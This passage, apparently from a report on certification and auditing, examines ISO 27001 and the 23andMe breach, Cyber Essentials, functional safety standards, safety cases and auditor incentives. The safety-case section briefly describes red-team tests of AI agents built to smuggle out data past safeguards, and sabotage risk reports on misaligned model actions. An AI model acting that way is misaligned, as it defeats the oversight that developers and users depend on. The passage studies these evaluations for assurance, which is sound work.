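Even with a sensible scope and a full set of controls, a certified system can fail if the company misjudges a risk. Between April and September 2023, an attacker got into 18,222 customer accounts at 23andMe by trying usernames and passwords stolen from other websites (credential stuffing). A feature for finding genetic relatives then exposed information about almost 7 million people, according to the *Joint investigation into a data breach at 23andMe* (2025) by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO).

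In the ICO's *Report a personal data breach* form, 23andMe had to state which preventive measures had been in place. Its answer began with a "rigorous privacy and security program" in accordance with ISO 27001 and two related standards. But its chief security officer told investigators that the company had not considered credential stuffing a high risk, although several published standards and guidelines identified it as a very likely form of attack. The company's safeguards reflected that judgement. Employees had to use a second login step, such as a code from a phone, but customers didn't, and about 78% of customers relied on a password alone. The company hired testers to attack its internal systems but never simulated credential stuffing on the customer login page. The two regulators concluded that a compulsory second step would very likely have prevented the breach.

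23andMe didn't revisit its risk assessment when warning signs appeared, either. In July 2023 the attacker logged in to one account more than a million times in a day and crashed the platform. In August someone wrote to the company claiming that 10 million customers' data had been stolen, and the security team dismissed the claim as a hoax. The company confirmed the breach only in October, after the data appeared for sale on Reddit.

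The ICO fined 23andMe £2.31 million for security failings that lasted from May 2018 to December 2024 (*Penalty Notice*, 2025). That period includes 23andMe's first certificate, its renewal and the whole of the breach. An auditor could have certified the company without breaking any rule, because the standard lets each organisation decide how customers should log in, based on its own access policy and risk assessment. Since the attack was so common, an auditor could easily have challenged the low rating as invalid, but if anyone did, the rating didn't change.

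23andMe still cites its certificates, telling customers on its page *Our Approach to Security* that outside auditors have confirmed that it meets or exceeds recognised security and privacy standards. That may well be accurate, but customers can't tell from it whether the company has assessed its risks well.

### What ISO/IEC 27701 adds for privacy

A company can keep personal data secure and still have no right to hold them, so ISO/IEC 27701 sets out a management system for privacy. The standard is intended for controllers and for processors, which handle data on a controller's behalf (ISO/IEC, 2025). A payroll company, for example, is a processor for the salary records of its clients' employees and a controller for those of its own staff.

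When an organization acts as a controller, it must record the purpose and legal basis of its processing, assess the effects on privacy, limit what it collects and handle people's requests to see or correct their data. When it acts as a processor, it must follow its clients' instructions. The auditor can sample deletion requests much as they would code changes, by picking a few and asking for the date received, the reply and proof that the data were deleted.

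The first edition of ISO/IEC 27701, from 2019, extended ISO/IEC 27001, so a company needed a security management system before it could certify its privacy work. The second edition, published in October 2025, is a standalone standard. BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 27701:2025* (2025) presents this change as a way to open the standard to organisations without ISO/IEC 27001 certification. DNV's *Updated version of ISO/IEC 27701 standard released* reports that the requirements and guidance are drawn from the old edition and the two main security standards. According to ISMS.online's *What's new in ISO 27701:2025*, the new edition has 78 controls in three tables, and certified companies have until October 2028 to switch.

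Unlike the 2019 edition, the 2025 edition doesn't require a security management system that meets ISO/IEC 27001. This will make the privacy certificate easier to get, but customers can no longer infer that a certified company has such a system. The company may have only the security controls that the privacy standard itself includes.

Neither edition counts as GDPR certification. For example, 23andMe announced an ISO 27701 certificate in 2020, but when the ICO decided on the company's fine, it found no relevant approved certification mechanism and left certification out of its decision.

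### Do certified companies have fewer breaches?

Researchers have mostly studied the business performance of certified companies, which is easier to measure than their security. One event study of 111 public announcements of ISO 27001 certification found a positive, statistically significant share-price reaction. This suggests that investors value the certificate, possibly because it helps companies win contracts. Podrecca combined an event study with a regression to examine the performance of 143 US-listed companies that adopted the standard.

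Results for profits are mixed. A comparison of twelve Tunisian banks between 2016 and 2023 found no significant effect of certification on return on equity (p = 0.827) but a delayed rise in revenue (p = 0.036), though twelve banks are too few to settle much. UKAS's *The economic value of accredited management systems certification report* (2026) covers management-system certificates in general. UKAS, the UK's accreditation body, has an interest in a favourable answer, but its analysis separates the raw difference between certified and uncertified firms from the change that follows certification. It found a strong association with revenue and productivity but only modest short-run causal effects. Better-run firms seem more likely to get certified.

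This selection problem affects the whole field. The World Bank's *The effects of adopting internationals standards* reviewed research on international standards of all kinds, including 22 studies that used econometric methods. These studies generally linked adoption to higher sales, profits, productivity and exports. But the reviewers found no randomised trials, and no experiments that robustly corrected for selection.

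The evidence on breaches is much thinner. In place of stronger evidence, certifiers have offered observations like the one in PECB's *No ISO 27001 certified companies among largest data breaches 2014-2015*. By PECB's own figures, only about 24,000 companies in the world were certified in 2014, so the largest breaches would mostly have hit uncertified companies even if certification made no difference. The 23andMe case doesn't prove certification ineffective either, because a single breach can't show how often certified companies suffer one.

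There is better evidence on security controls themselves. Simple comparisons can mislead because firms often invest in security after an attack, which can make the best-protected firms look like the most frequent victims. Researchers using survey data from Israeli firms addressed this with an instrumental variable, a factor that affects how many controls a firm adopts but should have no other connection with its breaches. They based theirs on questions about a cybersecurity directive, and found that firms that adopted more controls were less likely to suffer a breach. So certification should help if it leads firms to adopt controls they would otherwise lack, but how often it does so is largely unknown.

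### A fixed list: Cyber Essentials

Unlike ISO/IEC 27001, the UK government's Cyber Essentials scheme sets the same requirements for every applicant, with no risk assessment or statement of applicability. The requirements cover five technical areas: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, user access and protection against malware. For example, a company has to install updates for serious security flaws within 14 days of their release. At the basic level, the company completes a self-assessment and a certification body verifies the answers. At the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of its systems. Certificates last one year.

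The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which the firm Pye Tait carried out for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. Their answers are weak evidence about security. Of the current and former holders, 82% were confident that the controls protect against common threats, but the organisations that had never held a certificate were similarly confident in their own security, which the evaluators attributed to likely overconfidence. The current and former holders also thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls without the scheme.

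The evaluation also cites technical work from 2015 by Such and colleagues, who found that the controls mitigated 99% of the internet-based vulnerabilities they examined, while none were mitigated without them. This is evidence that the controls work when a company applies them, but it doesn't show how many certified companies keep applying them all year.

The UK government relies most on insurance data to show that Cyber Essentials works. DSIT reports that in 2022 organisations with Cyber Essentials made 80% fewer claims than others with the same insurance policy. By October 2024 the figure was 92%, and in *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* a minister told an audience that "we can now prove" the scheme works. A government press release from February 2026 repeats the 92% figure with the words "proving it works".

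A lower claim rate among certified firms does not prove that certification prevents claims. Suppose 1,000 careful firms each have a 1% chance of making a claim in a year, and 1,000 careless firms each have a 5% chance. If only the careful firms get certified, and they change nothing else, certified firms will still make 80% fewer claims. Comparing firms with the same policy removes differences in cover but not in carefulness. How firms get the insurance could also distort the figures. Certified firms receive it with the certificate at no extra cost, while uncertified firms presumably bought theirs, perhaps because they expected to need it.

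Certified firms are also such a small minority that they could easily differ from other firms. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations, fewer than 1%, held a certificate in February 2024. The UK government counted 38,591 basic certificates and 12,477 at the Plus level issued in the year to June 2025.

But in DSIT's survey, 35% of users said they first got certified mainly because government contracts required it, rather than out of caution. Comparing the change in their claims after certification with the change at similar firms without such contracts would be a much better test than the headline figure. The scheme probably does reduce common attacks, given the evidence on controls, but an effect as large as 92% is hard to believe.

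DSIT's survey also included 53 organisations with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate but no Cyber Essentials certificate. Of these, 42% said they met only some of the five sets of controls. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported, but the result fits how the standard works. A company can assess its risks, justify its exclusions and pass its audits, yet still lack protections that Cyber Essentials, a much cheaper scheme, requires.

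A fixed list works for Cyber Essentials because the most common attacks on ordinary companies are repetitive, but it can't cover threats peculiar to one product. A risk assessment can identify such a threat, for example a family-tree feature that exposes 7 million people when 18,000 logins are stolen, if the people doing the assessment think of it. An AI standard could combine the two, with compulsory controls for well-known hazards and a risk assessment for the rest, so that a developer couldn't skip a basic protection by giving the hazard a low score.

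## Functional safety standards and their use for machine learning

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with electronic control systems whose failure could injure someone, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant or the automatic brakes of a car. Its standards start from a risk assessment, as ISO/IEC 27001 does, but they also set requirements for each hazard rating. Higher ratings require stricter development methods and more independent reviewers. These requirements apply whenever a malfunction could cause physical harm, whatever category of data or substance is involved.

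The general standard, IEC 61508, dates from the late 1990s. *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems* (Ladkin, 2011) describes the standard's approach, in which engineers quantify the risk and reduce it until it is acceptable, as new at the time. Engineers had previously tried to find and fix everything that could go dangerously wrong, which came to look like an endless task. The automotive version, ISO 26262, followed in 2011.

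### From a hazard to an integrity level

Suppose a supplier is developing automatic emergency braking under ISO 26262. Its engineers first define the "item", which here comprises the radar, the camera, the computer that interprets their signals, and the command to the brakes. They also record the operating conditions: public roads, speeds up to 130 km/h, rain and darkness, and a driver who remains in charge. To identify hazards, they then ask what would happen if each function acted when it shouldn't, failed to act, or acted too late, and in which driving situations that would hurt someone.

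They rate each hazardous event for severity (0 to 3), for exposure, meaning how often cars are in that situation (0 to 4), and for controllability, meaning how hard it is for the people involved to avoid the harm (0 to 3). Two of the supplier's ratings might look like this:

| Event | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Sum | Level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard braking on a motorway with nothing ahead | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | D |
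| No braking when the car ahead stops suddenly | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 | A |

The standard has a lookup table that converts the ratings into an automotive safety integrity level, from A to D. If no rating is zero, adding them up gives the same result. A sum of 10 is level D, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A, while anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. The second event gets a lower level partly because the driver can usually still brake, whereas the driver behind a car that brakes for no reason may have no time to react.

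The engineers set a level D safety goal that the car must not brake hard unless there is an obstacle. They might meet it by requiring the radar and camera to agree, and by adding a simple, separate monitor that releases the brakes if the braking command lasts too long without confirmation. The software that carries out these requirements inherits level D. For this software, the standard strongly recommends certain methods, including tests showing that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The final assessor must be independent of the development department's management, budget and release decisions.

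The rating is the weak point of this process. If the engineers had argued that other cars rarely follow closely and rated exposure at 2, unintended braking would have received level B. IEC 61508 leaves more open. Its draft third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), neither sets the integrity level for any safety function nor prescribes how to determine it. A low score can therefore still spare a developer some work, as it did at 23andMe, unless an assessor objects.

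### What the assessor judges

Functional safety separates auditing safety procedures from judging whether a system is safe enough, two tasks that management-system certification tends to merge. *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019), a guide from the British industry group The 61508 Association, describes an audit as a check on whether people follow the safety procedures and whether those procedures are effective. In a functional safety assessment, the assessor uses the audit's findings and other evidence to judge whether the system achieves the required reduction in risk, and then recommends acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection.

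The assessor also has to ask whether the requirements are complete and sufficient. The auditor in the payroll example could report a missing code review but had little ground to object to a lax review policy, whereas a functional safety assessor is supposed to object. As The 61508 Association acknowledges, an assessment therefore relies more on the assessor's technical competence, so two assessors may well disagree.

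Testing a finished system finds many software faults, but it can't show that dangerous failures are as rare as the standards require. Engineers can estimate how often worn valves or ageing chips fail from large numbers of similar parts. Software doesn't wear out, and its faults are design errors that are present from the start and cause a failure only when a particular input occurs.

### The rule of three

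IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a system that works continuously, each level sets a maximum rate of dangerous failures, from 10⁻⁵ per hour at SIL 1 to 10⁻⁸ per hour at SIL 4.

Suppose a system fails at a constant but unknown rate of λ per hour, and one hour's outcome doesn't affect the next. The chance of getting through one hour is about 1 − λ, so the chance of getting through n hours without a failure is about (1 − λ)ⁿ, or very nearly e^(−λn). Now the system does run for n hours without failing. The 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which such a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

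e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, list the failure-free hours that each level would take, shown here with the equivalent in years for a single system:

| Level | Limit per hour | Failure-free hours (95%) | Years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
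| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁵ | 34 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁶ | 340 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁷ | 3,400 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁸ | 34,000 |

Running many copies at once accumulates test hours faster. A million cars driven for an hour a day would log 3 × 10⁸ hours in 300 days, but the system would already be on the road by then. The hours count only if the software stays the same and future inputs have exactly the same distribution as past ones. A developer who changes the software generally has to start again.

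*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, considers a typical aircraft target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Testers running 10,000 copies of a system that just met the target would wait 114 years, on average, for the first failure. The paper also rules out the shortcut of fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. Using data from a real program, Butler and Finelli calculated that reaching the target would require removing 23 bugs, the last of which would take about 340,000 years to appear.

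The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than independence would predict, evidently because programmers working separately find the same things difficult.

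*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000. To be confident after such a short test that the system will run for a million hours without failure, the observer must have been confident of about a million hours before the test.

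### Do the prescribed methods deliver?

In IEC 61508, that prior confidence comes from the development process. The IEC draft states that engineers can't generally put a probability on design faults, but it allows a developer to claim the target failure rate for a safety function if the work has met all the standard's requirements. According to Ladkin and Littlewood, the standard doesn't require anyone to demonstrate the reliability of the software itself.

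Bishop (2005), in *SILs and Software*, objects that there is "no technical basis" for linking the recommended techniques to the failure rates. He checked the link on a real project with 200,000 lines of code and a development process that complied with SIL 1. The team had found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous, and Bishop estimated that one or two dangerous faults remained when operational testing began. He used a worst-case bound that assumes developers fix each fault the first time it causes a failure. If a program enters T hours of realistic testing with N faults, its failure rate at the end is at most N/(eT), where e is about 2.718. After 1,060 hours of testing, the bound gave a mean time between dangerous failures of as little as 1,440 to 2,880 hours, whereas SIL 1 requires at least 100,000.

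The equipment then ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, so the bound may have been pessimistic. But by the rule of three, that record only supports a claim of at most one dangerous failure per thousand hours, which is a hundred times the SIL 1 limit. Bishop adds that the same methods leave more faults in a bigger program, so no list of methods can guarantee a failure rate by itself. The project was still acceptable because other protections could keep a software failure from causing an accident.

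A methods-based approach has its best record in aviation. Daniels and Tudor (2022) point out in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* that about 27,000 commercial jets were in service, yet nobody had attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to software that was developed under the aviation standard DO-178B and failed to meet its requirements. They also reject statistical models of software reliability. A program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without a fault and fail on 29 February 2020.

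Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, call the leap-day example a textbook mistake, because the tester should have sampled the dates on which the program would run. They accept that the flight record is impressive, but it took decades of flying to become so. To use it as evidence for the next aircraft, someone would have to show that past systems met their targets and that the standard was the reason. Their 1993 paper indicates how much confidence such evidence could give. If a method has succeeded in all n attempts, an observer with no prior opinion should give the next attempt a probability of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2), so ten successes would still leave a 1-in-12 chance that the next attempt falls short.

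Littlewood and Strigini have the better argument on this point, although the aviation record makes it hard to believe that the methods achieve little. Testing can also be enough when the target is modest. The software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England was allowed to fail up to once in 1,000 demands because it had a separate hard-wired back-up. Testers eventually showed with high confidence that it met this target, which at the 99% level takes about 4,600 demands in a row without a failure.

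Aviation's safety methods seem good at making code match a specification, but they depend on somebody having written the right one, and this gap matters for AI. In the accidents that Daniels and Tudor describe, the software met its requirements, but the requirements were unsafe. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, for instance, a sensor failed and the flight-control software pushed the nose down as specified.

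### What breaks with machine learning

An emergency braking camera has to recognise pedestrians, but nobody can completely specify what a pedestrian looks like. The developer trains a model on labelled pictures instead. An assessor checking whether the requirements are complete therefore has to look for what is missing from the pictures, such as people carrying umbrellas or pushing bicycles across a dark road.

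Code review doesn't work well for neural networks. The program that runs a network is short and consists mostly of repeated arithmetic, while the network's behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers. A few images can run nearly every line of the program, so a team could score close to 100% on the usual measures of test coverage and learn almost nothing about the network's behaviour. A reviewer who finds a wrong answer can't point to the line that caused it. Fixing it usually means more training, which can change the answers to other inputs, so the count of failure-free hours used in the rule of three has to restart.

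A camera can also cause an accident without malfunctioning, for example by mistaking a bridge's shadow for an obstacle. ISO 21448, a companion standard published in 2022, covers hazards from systems that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation.

Open-ended use is the hardest problem. Engineers can describe the roads, speeds and weather a car will encounter, even if incompletely. The developer of a general-purpose language model can't complete the item definition, the first step of the ISO 26262 procedure, because users decide what the model is for and where it operates. Without a driving situation, the developer can't rate exposure or controllability either. Risk identification would have to start from something other than a defined use, as it does in the EU's code of practice for such models.

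### New standards for AI components

Standards bodies have mostly responded by adding to the existing procedure. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles* (2024), applies to AI in mass-produced road vehicles and focuses on machine learning. It adds "output insufficiencies", such as a missed pedestrian, to the hardware faults and design errors that engineers already had to consider. It also covers data quality and completeness, ways to contain failures, and the evidence for an overall safety argument. It is a publicly available specification, which needs less consensus than a full international standard, and ISO already lists it as due for revision.

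Outside the car industry, the main text is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024). It distinguishes AI inside a safety function, AI that controls equipment guarded by a conventional safety function, and AI that engineers use as a design tool. The second is the easiest to certify. If a learned model steers a robot arm, a light curtain can cut the power when someone steps too close, and an assessor can check the curtain by established methods without understanding the model. A similar guard would help with a chatbot, but it would have to recognise bad advice, which no simple sensor can do.

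TR 5469 is a technical report and imposes no requirements, but its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from DIN, the German standards institute, Part 1 contains requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. Part 3, which gives worked examples, was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026.

The third edition of IEC 61508 will depend on that work. TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I, Class II needs extra methods that engineers can identify, and nobody has identified adequate methods for Class III. The IEC draft applies to Class I algorithms and, with the additional requirements of TS 22440, to Class II. It doesn't cover Class III, which would presumably include a large language model that made safety decisions by itself. Voting on the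 new edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's 2026 entry for the standard, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists publication as expected in early 2027.

UL 4600, from the US standards organisation UL, covers autonomous products such as driverless cars. UL first published it in 2020 and released the third edition in 2023. The standard requires the developer to write a safety case that addresses a long list of topics, and an independent assessor to check it. It doesn't prescribe a design method or a number of test miles.

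### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The IEC draft mentions safety cases as one way to show conformity with IEC 61508.

For the emergency braking system, the top claim might be that unintended hard braking poses no unreasonable risk on the roads where the car is sold. The supplier would support it with narrower claims: false alarms are rare, the monitor cancels most of them, and the supplier will notice if the rate rises after release. Each claim needs evidence. For false alarms, the evidence might be two million kilometres of recorded driving and reasons to think it resembles the driving customers will do. A reviewer can then challenge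 a specific step in the argument, for instance by pointing out that none of the recordings were made in snow.

This approach suits AI better than a fixed list of methods because the argument can use whatever evidence exists. It also forces the developer to make a specific claim. *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a report by an expert committee of the US National Research Council, argues that a claim of dependability must be explicit to be useful, because no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions.

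Researchers began to draft safety cases for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, in 2024, and more detailed examples followed. In 2025 Tomek Korbak and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute and Redwood Research, a non-profit, sketched one for a hypothetical AI agent working inside an AI company. Its main claim was that the agent wouldn't succeed if it tried to smuggle out sensitive data. The evidence came from a red team that built versions of the agent to steal data and tested them against the company's safeguards. The argument also depended on three other claims: that the red team had tried hard enough, that the safeguards would work as well in real use as in the test, and that the developer had extrapolated cautiously from the test to real use. A second example, by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, dealt with misuse by people. It used the effort a red team needed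 to get past a model's safeguards to estimate how much they would reduce the risk.

Anthropic went further and wrote an argument about a model that customers were using. In its pilot sabotage report of October 2025, it concluded that the risk of Claude Opus 4 contributing to a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions was very low but not completely negligible. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and agreed with the overall rating, though not with every step of the reasoning. In February 2026 Anthropic published a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and again rated the risk as very low but not negligible. These ratings are in words, and it would be hard to say what evidence could turn them into numerical failure rates like those in IEC 61508.

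Nancy Leveson, who worked on the software-version experiment, has long argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People who have to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and they stop when they have enough. She would rather have engineers try to show that it is unsafe. The standard example of this bias is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. It had a recent safety case, but an inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. They had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified.

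Defenders of safety cases reply that a written argument at least gives sceptics specific claims to challenge. Some methods now require authors to record "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false, and to answer each one or admit that they can't. Even Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, but in a shorter form that engineers would use, and he suggested calling them "risk cases" to discourage people from assuming safety.

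That reply seems right as long as the sceptic has enough access and some power. In Britain, an offshore operator can't start work until the regulator has accepted its safety case. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, five months before it published the report, and METR had no power to stop the release.

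## What happens when auditors are paid by those they audit

An auditor with full access to a system may still have a reason not to report its faults. Most companies choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor who reports faults risks losing the client. In a few cases, researchers or courts have compared such auditors' reports with the facts.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory hires an auditing firm, which visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. The scheme already barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to ban auditors who filed false reports.

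*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the regulator. They found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

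The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in two regions. About half stayed in the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- **Assignment:** Each factory had to use an auditor whom the researchers picked at random.
- **Payment:** A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- **Back-checks:** Staff from engineering colleges turned up unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
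- **Incentive pay:** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at factories in the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported only 7% of these factories as over the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% were. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit, with 73% falling between 75% and 100% of it. Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. The new system cut that by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

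Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the factories in the new system. So the improvement didn't come just from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, factories in the new system also polluted less than those in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread). Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, while the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because accurate reports put the worst polluters at the greatest risk of punishment. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases when its inspectors found a factory less than 50% over a limit, but in over 70% of cases when they found one at more than ten times the limit.

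The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A few very dirty factories in the old system account for part of the effect, and capping the top 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

### Why no single remedy gets the credit

Every factory in the new system got the whole package, so the experiment measures the combined effect of its parts. The sample was too small to test each part separately, and the researchers expected the parts to depend on one another. If nobody checked the readings, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. If auditors were randomly assigned but paid the old price, they could not have paid for the laboratory work.

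There is some evidence about individual parts of the new system. When incentive pay began, reported pollution in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one, after falling through the previous year. This suggests that paying for accuracy helped, but the researchers didn't randomise the timing, so something else could have changed that season. Auditors whose readings had recently been back-checked also became more accurate at factories in the old system, apparently because they realised they might be checked there too. There is no comparable evidence on random assignment or central payment alone.

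Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300. They also warn that the results could fade over a longer period, for example if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

### TRUSTe's privacy seals

Audits were mandatory for Gujarat's factories. When certification is voluntary, the companies with the most to hide may be the most eager to get it, a problem economists call adverse selection. For example, health insurance sold to everyone at one price appeals most to people who expect to be ill.

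TRUSTe was the best-known seller of privacy seals, which websites displayed on registration and checkout pages. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites that had a seal with sites that didn't. Edelman's data came from SiteAdvisor, whose advisory board he sat on. SiteAdvisor's automated systems signed up to websites with fresh email addresses, counted the junk mail that followed, and installed any software on offer to see if it contained spyware.

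| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

A seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one than untrustworthy sites. Edelman found that 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal (874 of 516,183), compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones (50 of 13,198). A well-informed visitor would therefore have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal. The gap remained when Edelman adjusted for traffic and type of site, and when he compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which can fail more of the tests.

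Edelman's explanation is that TRUSTe made certification too easy. It relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments, charged up to $7,999 a year, and earned no certification fee from sites it turned away. It had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. Untrustworthy sites could therefore profit from a reputation that better companies had built. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 later counted as untrustworthy, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006 did. This trend is approximate because Edelman had to judge the early members by their later behaviour.

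TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn a certificate and that every certified site had to make changes first. Even if both points are true, sites with the seal could still be worse than average, because a bad site may have improved only a little.

A better objection is that SiteAdvisor's tests covered behaviour that TRUSTe's rules allowed. Edelman acknowledges that a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week and keep its seal. He answers that people took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. His results show that the seal was a poor guide to what users cared about, but not that TRUSTe's members were breaking its rules.

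In November 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement of charges that TRUSTe had skipped the annual recertifications it promised more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe had also let clients keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. It agreed to pay $200,000. The following March, the FTC (2015) approved a final order that bars TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process.

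Stricter checking also had difficulties. BBBOnLine, a rival privacy seal, evaluated applicants in more detail, and only three of its 287 sites in the sample were untrustworthy. Three is too few for a reliable comparison, and the seal's apparent advantage disappeared when Edelman looked only at sites with downloads or forms. The scheme reported just 631 certificates, had a backlog of applicants, and later stopped accepting new ones.

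### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the gel it had declared. To sell implants in the EU, it needed a notified body to approve its quality system, and it used the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. After the fraud came to light in 2010, the French health ministry recommended that all women with the implants have them removed as a precaution, according to the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021).

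PIP's paperwork looked convincing, and its staff hid the unapproved gel during audits. But the auditors also checked PIP's orders for raw materials, which showed that from 2002 it bought too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it made, and that in 2004 it bought none. These facts appear in the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court.

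TÜV Rheinland argued that spotting the shortfall was harder than it sounds. PIP bought seven other gels from the same supplier, so an auditor would have had to separate the orders, work out how much gel each type of implant needed, and allow for existing stock. In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV Rheinland maintains that its role was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test the finished products. It also points out that the criminal courts convicted PIP and its managers of defrauding TÜV Rheinland.

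The civil courts disagreed for years about whether the certifier was liable. A commercial court in Toulon held it liable in 2013. An appeal court overturned that ruling in 2015, so hundreds of women would have to repay their damages, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that German courts had also sided with the certifier up to that point.

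One of the German cases reached the Court of Justice of the European Union as *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017). The court held that a notified body had no general duty under the medical devices directive to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not comply, the notified body had to take all necessary steps to fulfil its obligations. The court left the conditions for liability to national law.

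France's highest court then quashed the 2015 ruling. In February 2021, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) became the first appeal court to hold the certifier liable. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reported that it ordered payments of €3,000 each in a case covering more than 13,000 women. The Paris appeal court reached a similar conclusion that May, but only for the period from September 2006.

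In 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding of liability in the Paris case. Auditors from TÜV Rheinland's French sister company had repeatedly found serious problems with sterilisation and complaint handling, but played them down and recommended that PIP keep its certificate. The sister company, whose tasks included setting the notified body's fee, had also grown steadily closer to PIP. The court overturned one part of the Paris judgment because the gel purchases had justified an unannounced visit even before September 2006, and sent that part to the Lyon appeal court.

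If an auditor's duty begins only when there are warning signs, the auditor could benefit from not looking for them. The French ruling reduces that problem by counting signs in records that the auditors had been able to read, whether or not they understood them. The 2017 Medical Devices Regulation, which replaced the directive, goes further by requiring notified bodies to make unannounced audits of manufacturers of devices like these at least once every five years and to test samples of the product.

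### When certification comes with real improvement

Companies also pay the certifiers of their ISO management systems, yet some studies find that certified companies do better than uncertified ones. As with the Cyber Essentials insurance figures, part of the difference may be that companies already doing better are more likely to get certified. A study that follows similar companies over time can separate this selection effect from the effect of certification.

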